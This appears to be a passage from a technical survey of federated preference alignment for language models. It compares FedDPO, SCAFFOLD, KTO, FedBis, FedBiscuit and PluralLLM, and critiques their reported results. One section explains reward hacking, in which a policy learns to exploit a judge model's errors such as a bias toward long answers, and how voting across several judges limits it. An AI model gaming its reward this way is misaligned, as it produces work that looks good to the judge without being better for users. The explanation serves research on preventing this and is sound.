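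After training on UltraFeedback, the FedAvg model scored 4.52 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10. A model trained by one client alone scored 4.35, and the starting model scored 4.05. After training on HH-RLHF, the FedAvg model refused 39.0 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 31.4 per cent for the single-client model and 15.6 per cent for the starting model.

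Ye and colleagues give no error margins, but the size of the tests allows a rough estimate. If the grades on single questions have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.22, so chance could explain a lead of 0.17. The AdvBench result is less likely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 520 requests, of which FedAvg refused 203 and the lone client's model 163, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. On a third test, HHH, FedAvg leads by 75.9 to 74.1 per cent, but every score is a multiple of 1/58, so the lead is apparently a single question.

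The comparison also favours federation by giving it twice as much training. Both runs lasted 1,000 steps, but the federated run trained two clients at a time, so it processed 64,000 pairs instead of 32,000. If UltraFeedback was split equally among the five clients, the lone client went through its own pairs 2.6 times, while the federation went through the whole dataset about once. The main benefit of pooling is access to fresh data, so a fairer test would equalise the computation by giving the lone client twice as many steps.

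Pooling should help most when each client has very little data, as in *FedLLM-Bench*, where 747 Chatbot Arena users hold an average of 13 preference pairs each. On this dataset, Ye and colleagues report that FedAvg scored an average of 5.75 on two tests of chat quality, compared with 5.37 for local training and 5.14 for the starting model. The local training score comes from only two randomly chosen users. Both tests use general questions rather than the users' own prompts, so they show that pooling produces a better general assistant, but not whether a particular user would prefer it.

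### Corrections for client drift

FedProx adds a penalty (α/2)‖θ_i − θ‖² to each client's loss, where θ_i is the client's local model and θ is the model the server sent out at the start of the round. The penalty pulls the local model back towards θ, more strongly the further it has moved. The reference policy in DPO also discourages large changes, but it stays the same throughout training, while θ changes every round.

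In the earlier example of two parabolas, the shared optimum is 0.8, but FedAvg settles at 0.5 if the clients take unlimited local steps. With the penalty set to α = 10, it settles at 0.759. It also converges more slowly, because each round removes only 19 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.759, while a single round without the penalty goes all the way to 0.5.

SCAFFOLD, from Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each local step. Client i records c_i, the average of its gradients in the previous round, and the server computes the mean c of these records over all clients. The client then follows

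g_i − c_i + c

instead of its own gradient g_i. Subtracting c_i removes the pull that is peculiar to the client, and adding c replaces it with the pull of the whole group. The records are called control variates. If the two parabola clients have recorded their slopes at the shared optimum, both corrected slopes are zero there and neither client moves, however many local steps it takes.

The correction works only if last round's gradients still resemble this round's. The models move by a distance proportional to ηE, so the error can reach a multiple of ηEL, where L is the smoothness constant. SCAFFOLD's convergence proof therefore requires ηEL to be small.

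Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, argue that neural networks violate this condition. They trained small image classifiers on eight clients and measured the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, which corresponds to L. On the harder of their image datasets, sharpness rose during training and levelled off at a value that was inversely proportional to the step size and hardly depended on the number of local steps. In one SCAFFOLD run with η = 0.005, it levelled off near 1,250. At that step size and with their usual 32 local steps, the theory requires a sharpness of the order of 1/(ηE), or about 6.

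As sharpness rose, SCAFFOLD's steps matched the shared gradient less closely, while FedAvg's error hardly changed. This may explain why SCAFFOLD seldom beats FedAvg in deep networks. However, Khandelwal and colleagues studied only image classification, and training a small adapter on a pretrained language model for a few steps may never produce such high sharpness.

Other methods change only what the server does with the results of the clients' training. Let Δ be the clients' average move in a round. FedAvg adds Δ to the shared model. FedAvgM uses momentum on the server by keeping a running total u, which it replaces each round with γu + Δ and then adds to the model. FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam also adapt the step size by dividing each parameter's move by the square root of a running record of its past squared moves. This gives relatively larger steps to parameters whose moves have been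 small.

Momentum smooths out the jumps that occur when different clients take part in different rounds. It does not directly remove the error from drift, because training still settles only where Δ is zero, as in FedAvg. It helps indirectly by letting clients take shorter steps. With γ = 0.9, a steady Δ builds up to ten times its size, so clients can take steps a tenth as long and progress at about the same speed. For the two parabolas with ten local steps, this moves the point where training settles from 0.604 to 0.778.

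### Results of the corrections on preference data

Ye and colleagues tried these methods with DPO in both of their papers. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, then largely repeated the FedLLM-Bench experiment, with the open model JudgeLM-13B as the judge instead of GPT-4. The last two columns give the first-turn MT-Bench scores.

| Method | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench, both turns | HH-RLHF: harmful requests refused | Chatbot Arena users: judged by GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena users: judged by JudgeLM |
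|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.05 | 15.6% | 3.96 | 7.51 |
| One client alone | 4.35 | 31.4% | 4.12 | – |
| FedAvg | 4.52 | 39.0% | 4.44 | 7.84 |
| FedProx | 4.46 | 19.2% | 4.44 | 7.73 |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.16 | 44.8% | 4.53 | 8.01 |
| FedAvgM | 4.39 | 42.9% | 4.71 | 7.16 |
| FedAdagrad | – | – | 4.40 | 8.49 |
| FedYogi | – | – | 4.33 | 8.75 |
| FedAdam | – | – | 4.31 | 8.20 |

On UltraFeedback, no correction beats plain FedAvg. Ye and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the clients' data are IID. In their own results, SCAFFOLD, for instance, scores below local training on three of the five measures, although they write that all the federated methods beat local training on all five.

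The HH-RLHF results vary more. The model trained with SCAFFOLD refused harmful requests 5.8 percentage points more often than the one trained with FedAvg, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. The FedProx model refused them 12 points less often than the model of the client training alone, a gap too large to come from the choice of test questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that FedProx's penalty slowed learning, as it does in the parabola example.

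For the Chatbot Arena users, the two judges rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. The three adaptive methods take the bottom three places under GPT-4 and the top three under JudgeLM, while FedAvgM drops from first to last. Spadea and Seneviratne also trained without the 8-bit compression that Ye and colleagues used, but this hardly explains the reversal. In their experiment, FedYogi has the highest MT-Bench score with DPO and the lowest score on Vicuna, another test of chat quality. The differences in these columns are therefore poor evidence that any method handles drift better than the others.

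Clients probably drifted little in any case. For these users, Ye and colleagues replaced the benchmark's usual ten local steps with a number that would take each client through its data about three times over the whole of training. With 10 of the 747 clients in each of 200 rounds, a client takes part 2.7 times on average. A client with 13 pairs and a batch size of 8 therefore takes about two local steps each time, and with only one step there would be no drift. SCAFFOLD is also handicapped because a client waits about 75 rounds between turns, so its record c_i describes a much older model.

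Ye and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their instruction-tuning experiments, in which the corrections also added little. They suggest that a pretrained model is already more robust to differences between clients, and that a small adapter trained for a few steps is less likely to overfit to one client's data. This supports using plain FedAvg in such settings. But no experiment in the table combines a strong, deliberate difference in preferences with long local training, where the corrections would matter most.

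### Learning from single ratings

DPO needs pairs, but many users only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, can learn from such ratings, so it could bring more clients into the average. Let r be log(π_θ/π_ref) for the answer, the same quantity that DPO uses. Apart from optional weights, the loss is

1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one,

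where z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. DPO compares an answer with its rejected partner, while KTO compares it with this general baseline.

Spadea and Seneviratne compared KTO and DPO on the same data by splitting every Chatbot Arena pair into one answer labelled "good" and one labelled "bad". They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, with KTO and DPO under each of the seven federated methods. With FedAvg, KTO scored 8.14 on MT-Bench against 7.84 for DPO, and 8.51 against 8.03 on Vicuna. KTO also raised refusals on AdvBench from 12.5 to 15.8 per cent. Averaged over the seven methods, KTO led DPO by 0.37 points on MT-Bench, 0.47 on Vicuna and 2.1 percentage points on AdvBench.

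KTO won all 21 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since they share a starting model, a dataset and a judge, and Spadea and Seneviratne report no error margins. Still, chance alone would rarely make KTO win under all seven methods. A more serious concern is that splitting each pair gives KTO twice as many training examples. If the number of local steps grew with the amount of data, as it did in the original benchmark, KTO also had more training.

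Spadea and Seneviratne then randomly redistributed the labelled answers among the clients, keeping the number per client the same. This removes most of the systematic differences between users, so it is better read as a test of whether those differences did any harm than as a test of whether KTO copes with heterogeneous data, which is how they present it. If the differences were harmful, the redistributed data should produce better models. It did so in only 8 of the 21 comparisons with the original allocation, and under FedAvg the original allocation produced the better model on all three tests. This favours the averaged model, at least for general chat quality and with so few local steps.

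### Personal feedback in the reward

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, keep reinforcement learning instead of replacing it with DPO. Each client has its own reward function,

R_i = R_i⁰ + wH_i,

where R_i⁰ is a reward from the task itself, H_i is the user's feedback and w sets how much the feedback counts. On each local step, the client generates outputs with its current model, collects feedback on them, computes the reward and adjusts the model to raise it. After E steps it sends the server only the change in its parameters, and the server averages these changes as in FedAvg.

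The shared objective J is the average expected reward over the clients. The convergence theorem assumes that gradients are smooth and never longer than G, that their random error has bounded variance ζ_g², and that the feedback never exceeds H_max in size. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. Under this condition, the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the distance of J from its best value J*, so training cannot get stuck at a point that is not optimal. With step size 1/(LE), the expected shortfall of the averaged parameters after R rounds is at most

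(L/(μR)) (J* − J(θ₀)) + (G² + ζ_g²)/(2μN) + (L/μ) w H_max,

where θ₀ is the starting model.

More rounds shrink only the first term. The second falls as clients join, and the third stays the same unless the users' feedback receives less weight. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training ends near the optimum. Even this guarantee may be weak, because the assumptions alone limit the shortfall to G²/(2μ) for any parameters, including those of the untrained model. If LwH_max is larger than G²/2, the theorem adds nothing to this limit.

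The second term is also doubtful, because its proof wrongly treats drift as random noise that averages out over many clients. With the theorem's step size and ten local steps, the two parabola clients settle at 0.744 instead of 0.8, and a thousand clients, half of them copies of A and half copies of B, would settle there too. If w = 0, the theorem has no other term to cover that error. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is also a strong assumption for a language model, though Fan and colleagues defend it by citing other work on reinforcement learning that uses it.

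The FedRLHF paper reports tests on two tasks with simulated feedback. In the first, ten users from the MovieLens dataset trained a small network to predict which films they would rate at 4 stars or more. A rule-based program simulated each user's feedback, reporting whether a prediction was too high or too low and which of two films the user liked better. Average accuracy rose from 62.9 to 77.7 per cent over five rounds, with standard deviations of about 3 points over five runs. But rank correlations for individual users ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 in the last round, so the shared model improved on average while its film rankings barely matched some users' tastes.

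In the second task, five clients with about 10,000 film reviews each trained GPT-2 to write reviews with a desired sentiment. The reward combined a sentiment classifier's score with a measure of fluency, and the weight on sentiment ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across clients. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds, and after roughly 1,500 samples it passed that of centralised training. These results come from a single random seed. The disagreement between clients was also mild, because they all wanted both sentiment and fluency and differed only in how much weight they gave each.

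### Conflict, and adapting the model afterwards

If clients want opposite things, a model can score well on average and still serve some of them badly. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that methods with one shared model impose "a consensus that does not exist". They tested this on HH-RLHF by giving half the clients only helpfulness pairs and the other half only harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of a frozen baseline model.

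With ten clients and a language model of half a billion parameters, FedDPO won 77 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness but only 48 per cent on helpfulness. With 100 clients, the figures fell to 67 and 41 per cent. Training therefore left the model less helpful than the baseline, even though half the clients had preferences only for helpfulness.

Koo and colleagues' own method gives the model a short vector describing the client, inferred from that client's pairs. With ten clients it won 89 per cent on harmlessness and 66 per cent on helpfulness, far beyond the reported margins of 1 to 2.5 points. Unlike FedDPO, it also works in two stages. The clients train only a model of their preferences, and the server then trains the language model. But a two-stage method from Wu and colleagues that has no client vector did about as badly as FedDPO, so the vector probably accounts for much of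 the gain.

This is good evidence that one shared model can fail a large group of clients, but weaker evidence that conflicting values cause the failure. The two halves of HH-RLHF also differ in their prompts, so the client's vector indicates which kind of prompt to expect. A small model may have generalized its refusals to harmless questions. Koo and colleagues did not compare FedDPO with ordinary DPO on the pooled data, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from federated training and how much from sharing one model.

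Supporters of averaging can reply that each client can continue training the shared model on its own pairs. FedRLHF already does much the same, since the server sends every client the same model and a client's personal version is the one it has after its local training steps. An instruction-tuning experiment in OpenFedLLM shows why this further training may be useful. Four clients held general, mathematical, programming and financial data, and FedAvg produced the best all-round model. On finance, however, it scored 0.805, against 0.834 for the client that trained on financial data alone, and it also scored below the specialist clients in mathematics and programming.

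The closest test with preference data comes from Koo and colleagues, who trained a model on ten clients and then inferred vectors for ten new ones without changing the model's parameters. For the new clients, their method won 63 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 91 per cent on harmlessness, almost as many as for the clients it had trained on. FedDPO won 47 and 79 per cent. So a federated model can adapt to people who join after training, but this one was trained to use client vectors from the start. Koo and colleagues did not test the reply's proposal, which is to fine-tune the FedDPO model on a new client's own pairs.

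Giving each client a private part of the model during training does not clearly beat plain averaging. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) gave each client a private adapter on top of an averaged model. The gradient norm was consistently lower than with FedDPO, but they call the result only "competitive" in training loss and in per-client reward accuracy, which is how often the model ranks a client's own preference pairs correctly.

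## The case for combining preferences before training the policy

Clients can also train a model to judge answers, or simply report scores, instead of training the policy themselves. The server combines their judgements into one signal and trains the policy on it. Telling which of two answers is better is easier than writing a good one, so a smaller model may be enough, and client drift then distorts only that model. The server can also combine the judgements by a rule that people can read and debate, such as a majority vote. FedDPO instead averages parameters, which can give a client with strong preferences more influence than its weight in the average suggests.

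### FedBis: one shared selector

Wu and colleagues' basic method, FedBis, uses a binary selector as its judge. This is a language model that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". An ordinary reward model scores the two answers separately and must keep both computations in memory for each update, which is hard on small devices.

1. Each client asks a language model questions, receives two answers to each and marks the better one. It enters every pair into its training set twice, once in each order, so that the selector gains nothing by favouring a position.
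2. The clients train one shared selector with FedAvg, using a cross-entropy loss.
3. The server takes prompts of its own, generates several answers to each with the policy, and lets the finished selector label every possible pair of answers.
4. The server trains the policy on these labels with DPO, without contacting the clients again.

The labels record only which answer the selector chose. A probability of 0.51 for answer A produces the same label as 0.99, so the policy never learns how strong or contested the preference was.

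### FedBiscuit: groups and a vote

FedBiscuit replaces the single selector with several. It uses an odd number, so their vote cannot tie. In a warm-up phase, the server trains the selectors one after another for 50 rounds each, drawing clients at random. The selectors differ because different clients took part in training each one.

To group the clients, the server sends them all the selectors, and each client reports every selector's loss on pairs it has held back. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If a selector gets too many clients, the server moves the surplus to other selectors until the group sizes differ by at most one. Wu and colleagues want equal groups because a selector trained by only a few clients may overfit to them. From then on, clients train only their own group's selector, and the server regroups them every 50 or 100 rounds.

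A group may have few clients, or none, in a given round, so the server updates its selector φ cautiously:

φ ← (1 − Σ λ_i) φ + Σ λ_i φ_i,

where the sums run over the group's clients in this round, φ_i is client i's trained selector and λ_i is its weight among all N clients. This rule is very slow. With 53 equally weighted clients, 5 per round and three selectors, the λ_i for one selector add up to about 0.03 on average, so the selector moves only 3 per cent of the way towards its clients' versions. The 350 rounds after the warm-up then move it about as far as 11 rounds of ordinary averaging. Unless the code rescales the weights, most of what the selectors learn comes from the warm-up, before any grouping.

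When training ends, each selector votes on every pair of answers, and the majority decides the label.

### How several selectors limit reward hacking

A policy trained against a selector can learn to exploit the selector's errors, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the selector wrongly favours long answers, the policy learns to write long answers whether or not they are better. With several selectors, most of them must favour an answer, so it is harder for the policy to gain by exploiting an error that only one of them makes.

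Majority voting helps only if the selectors make different mistakes. If each one mislabels 20 per cent of pairs independently, a majority of three mislabels 10.4 per cent and a majority of five 5.8 per cent. FedBiscuit's selectors share a base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters, so many of their errors probably coincide. The title of one of the papers from which Wu and colleagues take the idea states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

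FedBis also gives the policy less opportunity for hacking than ordinary RLHF, because the server labels the answers once, before DPO begins. The policy can learn the errors in those labels, but it cannot keep testing new answers on the selector until the selector wrongly picks one. Wu and colleagues do not measure hacking separately, so their results show only whether using several selectors produces a better policy overall.

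### Results for FedBis and FedBiscuit

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on the benchmarks described earlier, which use 53 TL;DR labellers and 200 clients with Reddit questions from SHP. Training lasted 500 rounds, with 30 local steps per round. Five TL;DR clients or ten SHP clients took part in each round, so on average a TL;DR client trained in about 47 rounds and an SHP client in about 25. The policies were Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B.

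For TL;DR, a judge model called Auto-J compared each policy's summaries of 6,553 posts with human-written ones. The untrained Gemma policy won 67.3 per cent of the comparisons and the untrained LLaMA policy won 76.8 per cent. After training with FedDPO, Gemma won 49.0 per cent and LLaMA won 77.0 per cent. The table gives the percentages for policies trained on the selectors' labels.

| Selector's base model | Policy | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors |
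|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | Gemma-2B | 86.7 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-7B | 89.6 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma-2B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.2 | 91.3 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | Gemma-2B | 82.6 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Every version beat the untrained policy. A selector with half a billion parameters improved a policy with seven billion, which supports the claim that clients can work with a much smaller model. Using several selectors beat using one only when the selectors were Gemma models. Wu and colleagues explain that grouping helps little on TL;DR because the labellers largely agreed.

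They expected grouping to help more on the Reddit questions, where clients differ more. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's, with a correction for length. With LLaMA, the best version of FedBiscuit won 5.63 per cent of comparisons and the best version of FedBis won 5.25 per cent, each with a margin of error of over 0.3 points. With Gemma, FedBis won more often than FedBiscuit, at 4.58 per cent against 4.14. These differences are too small to show that grouping helps.

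The lead over FedDPO is larger but may have another cause. FedDPO trained the policies on answers written by other people or models, while FedBis trained them on pairs of their own answers, which Wu and colleagues suggest makes it easier for a policy to improve. FedDPO would have the same advantage if clients judged the policy's own answers, as FedBis intends.

It is also unclear how much the clients' preferences contributed. The prompt for the SHP selector already specifies a response that is "precise, concise, and casual", so even an untrained selector would have some basis for choosing. The published tables don't include a policy trained on an untrained selector's labels, a comparison that would show how much the federated training added.

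### PluralLLM: predicting what each group wants

In another version of the approach, clients score the policy's answers throughout its training, which requires a way to produce scores without asking people each time. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, train a small network for this purpose. Each client is a group of people, such as one country's respondents to an opinion survey. The network receives a few survey questions with the share of the group that chose each answer, and it predicts the shares for a new question. These examples indicate which group's answers to predict, so one shared network can serve groups with opposite views.

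Sixty per cent of the groups trained the predictor with FedAvg for 1,300 rounds. In each round, all of them made six passes over samples of their own data. The predictor then scored about 4 per cent higher on the remaining groups than one trained centrally, and served them about equally well.

Srewa and colleagues also report that the federated predictor converged 46 per cent faster than the central one, in 634 rounds rather than 1,180 epochs. But each round included six passes over each group's data and each central epoch only one, so the federated predictor had made 3,804 passes by convergence, more than three times as many as the central one. The comparison shows that the federated predictor needs few rounds, but it does not show that it learns faster. The extra training may also explain its higher score.

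### Four rules for combining scores

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used the predictor to train Gemma-2B on a Pew Research Center survey of 2,554 multiple-choice questions, with each country in the survey as a client. They say they used all available countries but do not give the number.

The server trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step, the policy answered a batch of questions, either by giving a probability for each option or by ranking the options. The server sent these answers to every group. Each group used PluralLLM and a few of its own examples to predict its preferences, scored the policy's answers against those predictions and returned the scores. The server combined the scores for each answer into one reward and used it to update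 the policy.

With G groups and a score r_g from group g, three of the rules are

average: (1/G) Σ r_g, minimum: min r_g, maximum: max r_g.

The fourth is adaptive and gives more weight to groups that the policy has served badly so far. If h_g is group g's past score, its weight is

a_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k)/0.1),

and the reward is log[(1/G) Σ exp(a_g r_g)]. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. The server uses this formula only if the scores are unequal enough, which it measures with a fairness index, the average over all questions of

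1 / (1 + (s/μ)²),

where μ is the mean of the groups' scores and s their standard deviation. If the index is 0.9 or higher, the server takes the plain average. An index of 1 means that all groups give the same score, which may be equally good or equally bad.

In an invented example, three groups score one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average and the maximum favour the first answer, while the minimum favours the second, which is better for the third group. The adaptive rule also favours the second answer if the third group has been well behind, as with past scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. If the past scores are closer, such as 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55, it favours the first.

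### Alignment and fairness under each rule

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki tested the rules again in *APPA* (2026). They smoothed the past scores over time and raised the threshold for the plain average from 0.9 to 0.99. They used three small models and a second survey, which divides Americans by characteristics such as religion, income and party.

The table compares the two studies on the same task, in which Gemma-2B ranks the options in the international survey. A ranking earns points for each position that matches the group's own ranking, with more points for the top positions. With four options, the positions are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points, so a random ranking scores 0.25 on average.

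| Rule | 2025: fairness | 2025: average score | 2025: lowest group | 2026: fairness | 2026: average score | 2026: lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

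In both studies, the adaptive rule has the highest fairness index and the highest average score. Its effect on the worst-served group is less clear. In the 2026 study, it raised that group's score by 28 per cent compared with averaging, which is the headline result of *APPA*. In the 2025 study, averaging gave that group its highest score, although Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule did. Neither table gives error margins, and the worst-served group's score under the same rule differs by 0.11 between the studies, as much as the largest difference between rules.

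The minimum did not serve the worst-off group best in either column, though it might be expected to. It uses only one group's score for each answer. It did better in some of the tests on the American survey. With a Llama model of three billion parameters, the lowest group scored 0.294 under the minimum, 0.285 under adaptive weights and 0.270 under averaging. However, the average score was only 0.434 under the minimum, compared with 0.499 under adaptive weights and 0.475 under averaging.

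Some of the 2025 comparisons do not test the adaptive rule, because it falls back on the average when the fairness index is above 0.9. When the policy predicted probabilities and the groups scored them by cosine similarity, the index was 0.97 even before PPO, and the adaptive rule and the average have the same average rank correlation, 0.28. The 2025 paper also defines two of its rewards as distances, for which lower is better, so a policy trained to raise them would move away from the groups' preferences. The distances fell in the experiments, so the code presumably reverses the sign. *APPA* gives the corrected formula for the distance it keeps.

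A more general weakness is that Srewa and colleagues use PluralLLM both for the rewards and as the standard for judging the finished policy. A high score shows that the policy agrees with PluralLLM's predictions, so it reflects the groups' real opinions only as far as those predictions do.

### What clients send, and how often

| Method | The server sends | The client returns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
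| FedDPO | policy or its adapter | trained version | each round in which the client takes part |
| FedBis | selector's adapter | trained version | each round in which the client takes part |
| FedBiscuit | one selector's adapter; all of them at regrouping | trained version; one loss per selector at regrouping | as FedBis, plus regrouping with all clients |
| Score aggregation | the policy's answers | one score per answer | every PPO step, from all groups |

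Regrouping adds a lot of communication. With three selectors, the TL;DR clients regroup seven times after the warm-up, which adds 53 × 3 × 7 = 1,113 downloads to the 2,500 needed for training. On SHP, regrouping adds 2,400 downloads to the 5,000 for training. It also requires every client to be reachable at the same time, which is hard to ensure when the clients are phones.

A thousand scores take up about 4 kilobytes, compared with 8 megabytes for an adapter in OpenFedLLM. But the groups must first train the predictor together, and then be available at every step of the policy's training. With FedBis, the clients finish their part before the policy's training begins.

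### Drift in the selectors

Client drift still occurs when clients train a judge instead of the policy, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Drift can build up over thirty local steps, and clients hold very different amounts of data. In the TL;DR benchmark, the largest client has 12,985 pairs and the smallest has only one, on which it would train for the whole round. Wu and colleagues respond with FedBiscuit, which groups clients with similar preferences because their updates should move the judge in similar directions. Score aggregation avoids drift in the policy because no client trains it, but the PluralLLM predictor can still drift during its six local passes.

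*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) proposes another approach, for models that handle both images and text. Each client keeps its own reward model, and the clients jointly train only a router that estimates which reward model suits a given sample. During training, the router learns to assign each client's samples to that client's model. This works if clients have different kinds of prompts, but the router can't distinguish between two clients who label the same pairs in opposite ways.

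### Privacy of scores and selectors

A client that returns scores may reveal its preferences without sending the preference data itself. Suppose a question has four options and a group scores the policy's probabilities by their cosine similarity to its preference vector, which lists the share of the group that prefers each option. The server knows the probabilities, so each score gives it one linear equation for the direction of that vector. Scores for four suitable sets of probabilities determine the direction, and because the shares must add up to one, they also determine the shares. Random variation in the predictor's examples makes the result less exact, but the server can repeat the question. This does little harm when the groups are countries, because the survey results are public. If the scores reflected one person's views on religion or health, they would be nearly as sensitive as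 the data.

For FedBis, Wu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the combined selector but not each client's version. It protects less in FedBiscuit, where five TL;DR clients are divided among three selectors in each round. A selector often has only one participant, so the server sees that client's update. The server also sees which group each client belongs to. Secure aggregation could also let the server see only the average of the groups' scores, but the minimum and the adaptive rule, as described, need each group's scores separately.

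### Minorities and majority votes

FedBiscuit's equal-sized groups disadvantage small minorities. With 53 clients and three selectors, each group has 17 or 18 members, so five clients who share an unusual preference must train a selector together with at least twelve others. Even a minority large enough to fill a group is outvoted whenever the other two selectors agree against it.

A single averaged reward model can be worse. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 clients who wanted either simple or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones. Two groups of 15 clients wanted simple answers, and two groups of 5 wanted PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds of FedAvg, the shared reward model ranked 98 per cent of pairs correctly for one of the large groups but only about 10 per cent for one of the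 small ones. If a server used this model to label training data, about nine in ten labels would contradict that small group's preferences.

FedBiscuit did not find the groups reliably, although grouping should help here. Even when all four groups were the same size, its reward models ranked only 69 per cent of their clients' pairs correctly, compared with 92 per cent for models trained centrally on the true groups. Kim and colleagues then reset all the models to a common starting point at every regrouping, and this version recovered the unequal groups exactly. The problem was therefore how FedBiscuit forms groups, at least in this artificial test with a single random seed. With real TL;DR labellers, grouping did not improve accuracy: FedBiscuit's models were correct 59.1 per cent of the time, and a single averaged model 60.8 per cent.

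Even if the server found the right groups, it would still have only one policy to train. When Koo and colleagues tested conflicting preferences with 100 clients, FedBiscuit won 42 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 69 per cent on harmlessness. Both results are within the margins of error of FedDPO's.

### The server's prompts and computing power

FedBis moves much of the work to the server, which must generate the answers, label them and train the policy. That suits a company with a data centre better than a group of hospitals without one. Wu and colleagues consider the shift worthwhile because the clients' devices are less powerful than the server.

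The server's prompts are harder to replace. Wu and colleagues used 42,782 Reddit posts for the summaries, and for the questions they compared Reddit prompts with 44,578 prompts from a safety dataset. With FedBis and the same selector, the safety prompts raised Gemma's win rate from 3.85 to 4.58 per cent, though there were at least ten times as many safety prompts as Reddit prompts. If clients keep their medical questions private, the server may have few prompts like them. The policy will then have little chance to learn what patients and doctors prefer, even if the selector has learned it.

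## The case for keeping part of each model private

Combining preferences on the server still produces one policy that every client has to use. Other researchers think averaging destroys information about how users differ, so they divide each client's model into a shared part, which learns what users have in common, and a personal part, which learns the rest. Jiang and Sarkar give the example of an intensive-care doctor and a casual user rating restaurant suggestions, whose preferences "should not be averaged away".

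Private parameters can resolve a conflict between clients that a single shared model cannot. If two equally weighted clients label the same pair in opposite ways, the distance between their gradients in a shared model stays the same throughout training. If each client also has private parameters, the margin can be +3 for one and −3 for the other. Both clients then get the ranking they want, and the factor on v falls from β/2 to about 0.05β. If v is roughly the same in both models, gradient diversity on this pair drops to less than 1 per cent of its former value.

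Three designs from 2026 differ in which parts of the model clients share. In FedPDPO, by Zhu, Yi and colleagues, clients share a small adapter and keep the model's output layer local. In Jiang and Sarkar's pFedDPO, clients instead share the whole base model and keep their own adapters. Koo and colleagues' FedVPA-GP, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the same parameters for all clients and describes each user with a short vector.

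| Method | What the server combines | What is specific to a client | What a client sends each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPDPO | a LoRA adapter | output layer, reward head and bottleneck adapter, about 39 million parameters | about 0.3 million numbers |
| pFedDPO | the whole base model | a LoRA adapter, about 147,000 parameters | about 82 million numbers |
| FedVPA-GP | a selector that judges answers | a vector of 32 numbers | the selector's trained parts and 64 numbers about the user |

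### FedPDPO: a shared adapter and a personal head

Zhu and colleagues mainly used DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and froze its main body. Each client trains four additional or copied parts:

- a LoRA adapter of rank 8, the only part that the server averages
- a bottleneck adapter, which compresses the model's 768 features to 256, expands them again and adds the result to the originals, so that the client can reweight features shaped by everyone's data
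- its own copy of the output layer, or head, which turns features into probabilities for the next token
- a reward head, a small network that averages the features over a whole answer and gives the answer a score

The reward head changes the DPO loss. Let d be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO margin, so that m = βd, and let u be the reward head's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The client then minimises

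−log σ(β(d + w s u)).

The factor s is the average size of d in a batch divided by the average size of u, which puts the two on the same scale. The weight w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, so the reward head supplies about a third of the combined margin at the start and 60 per cent at the end.

Zhu and colleagues added this head because they expect DPO's built-in scores to generalise poorly when preferences vary widely, but it is not obvious how the head improves the policy. Their test counts a pair as correct if the language model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, without using the reward head. When the reward head already ranks a training pair correctly, it weakens the policy's update on that pair, because the combined margin is larger. Any benefit probably comes through the features, since the reward head's gradient also updates the bottleneck adapter and the shared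 adapter.

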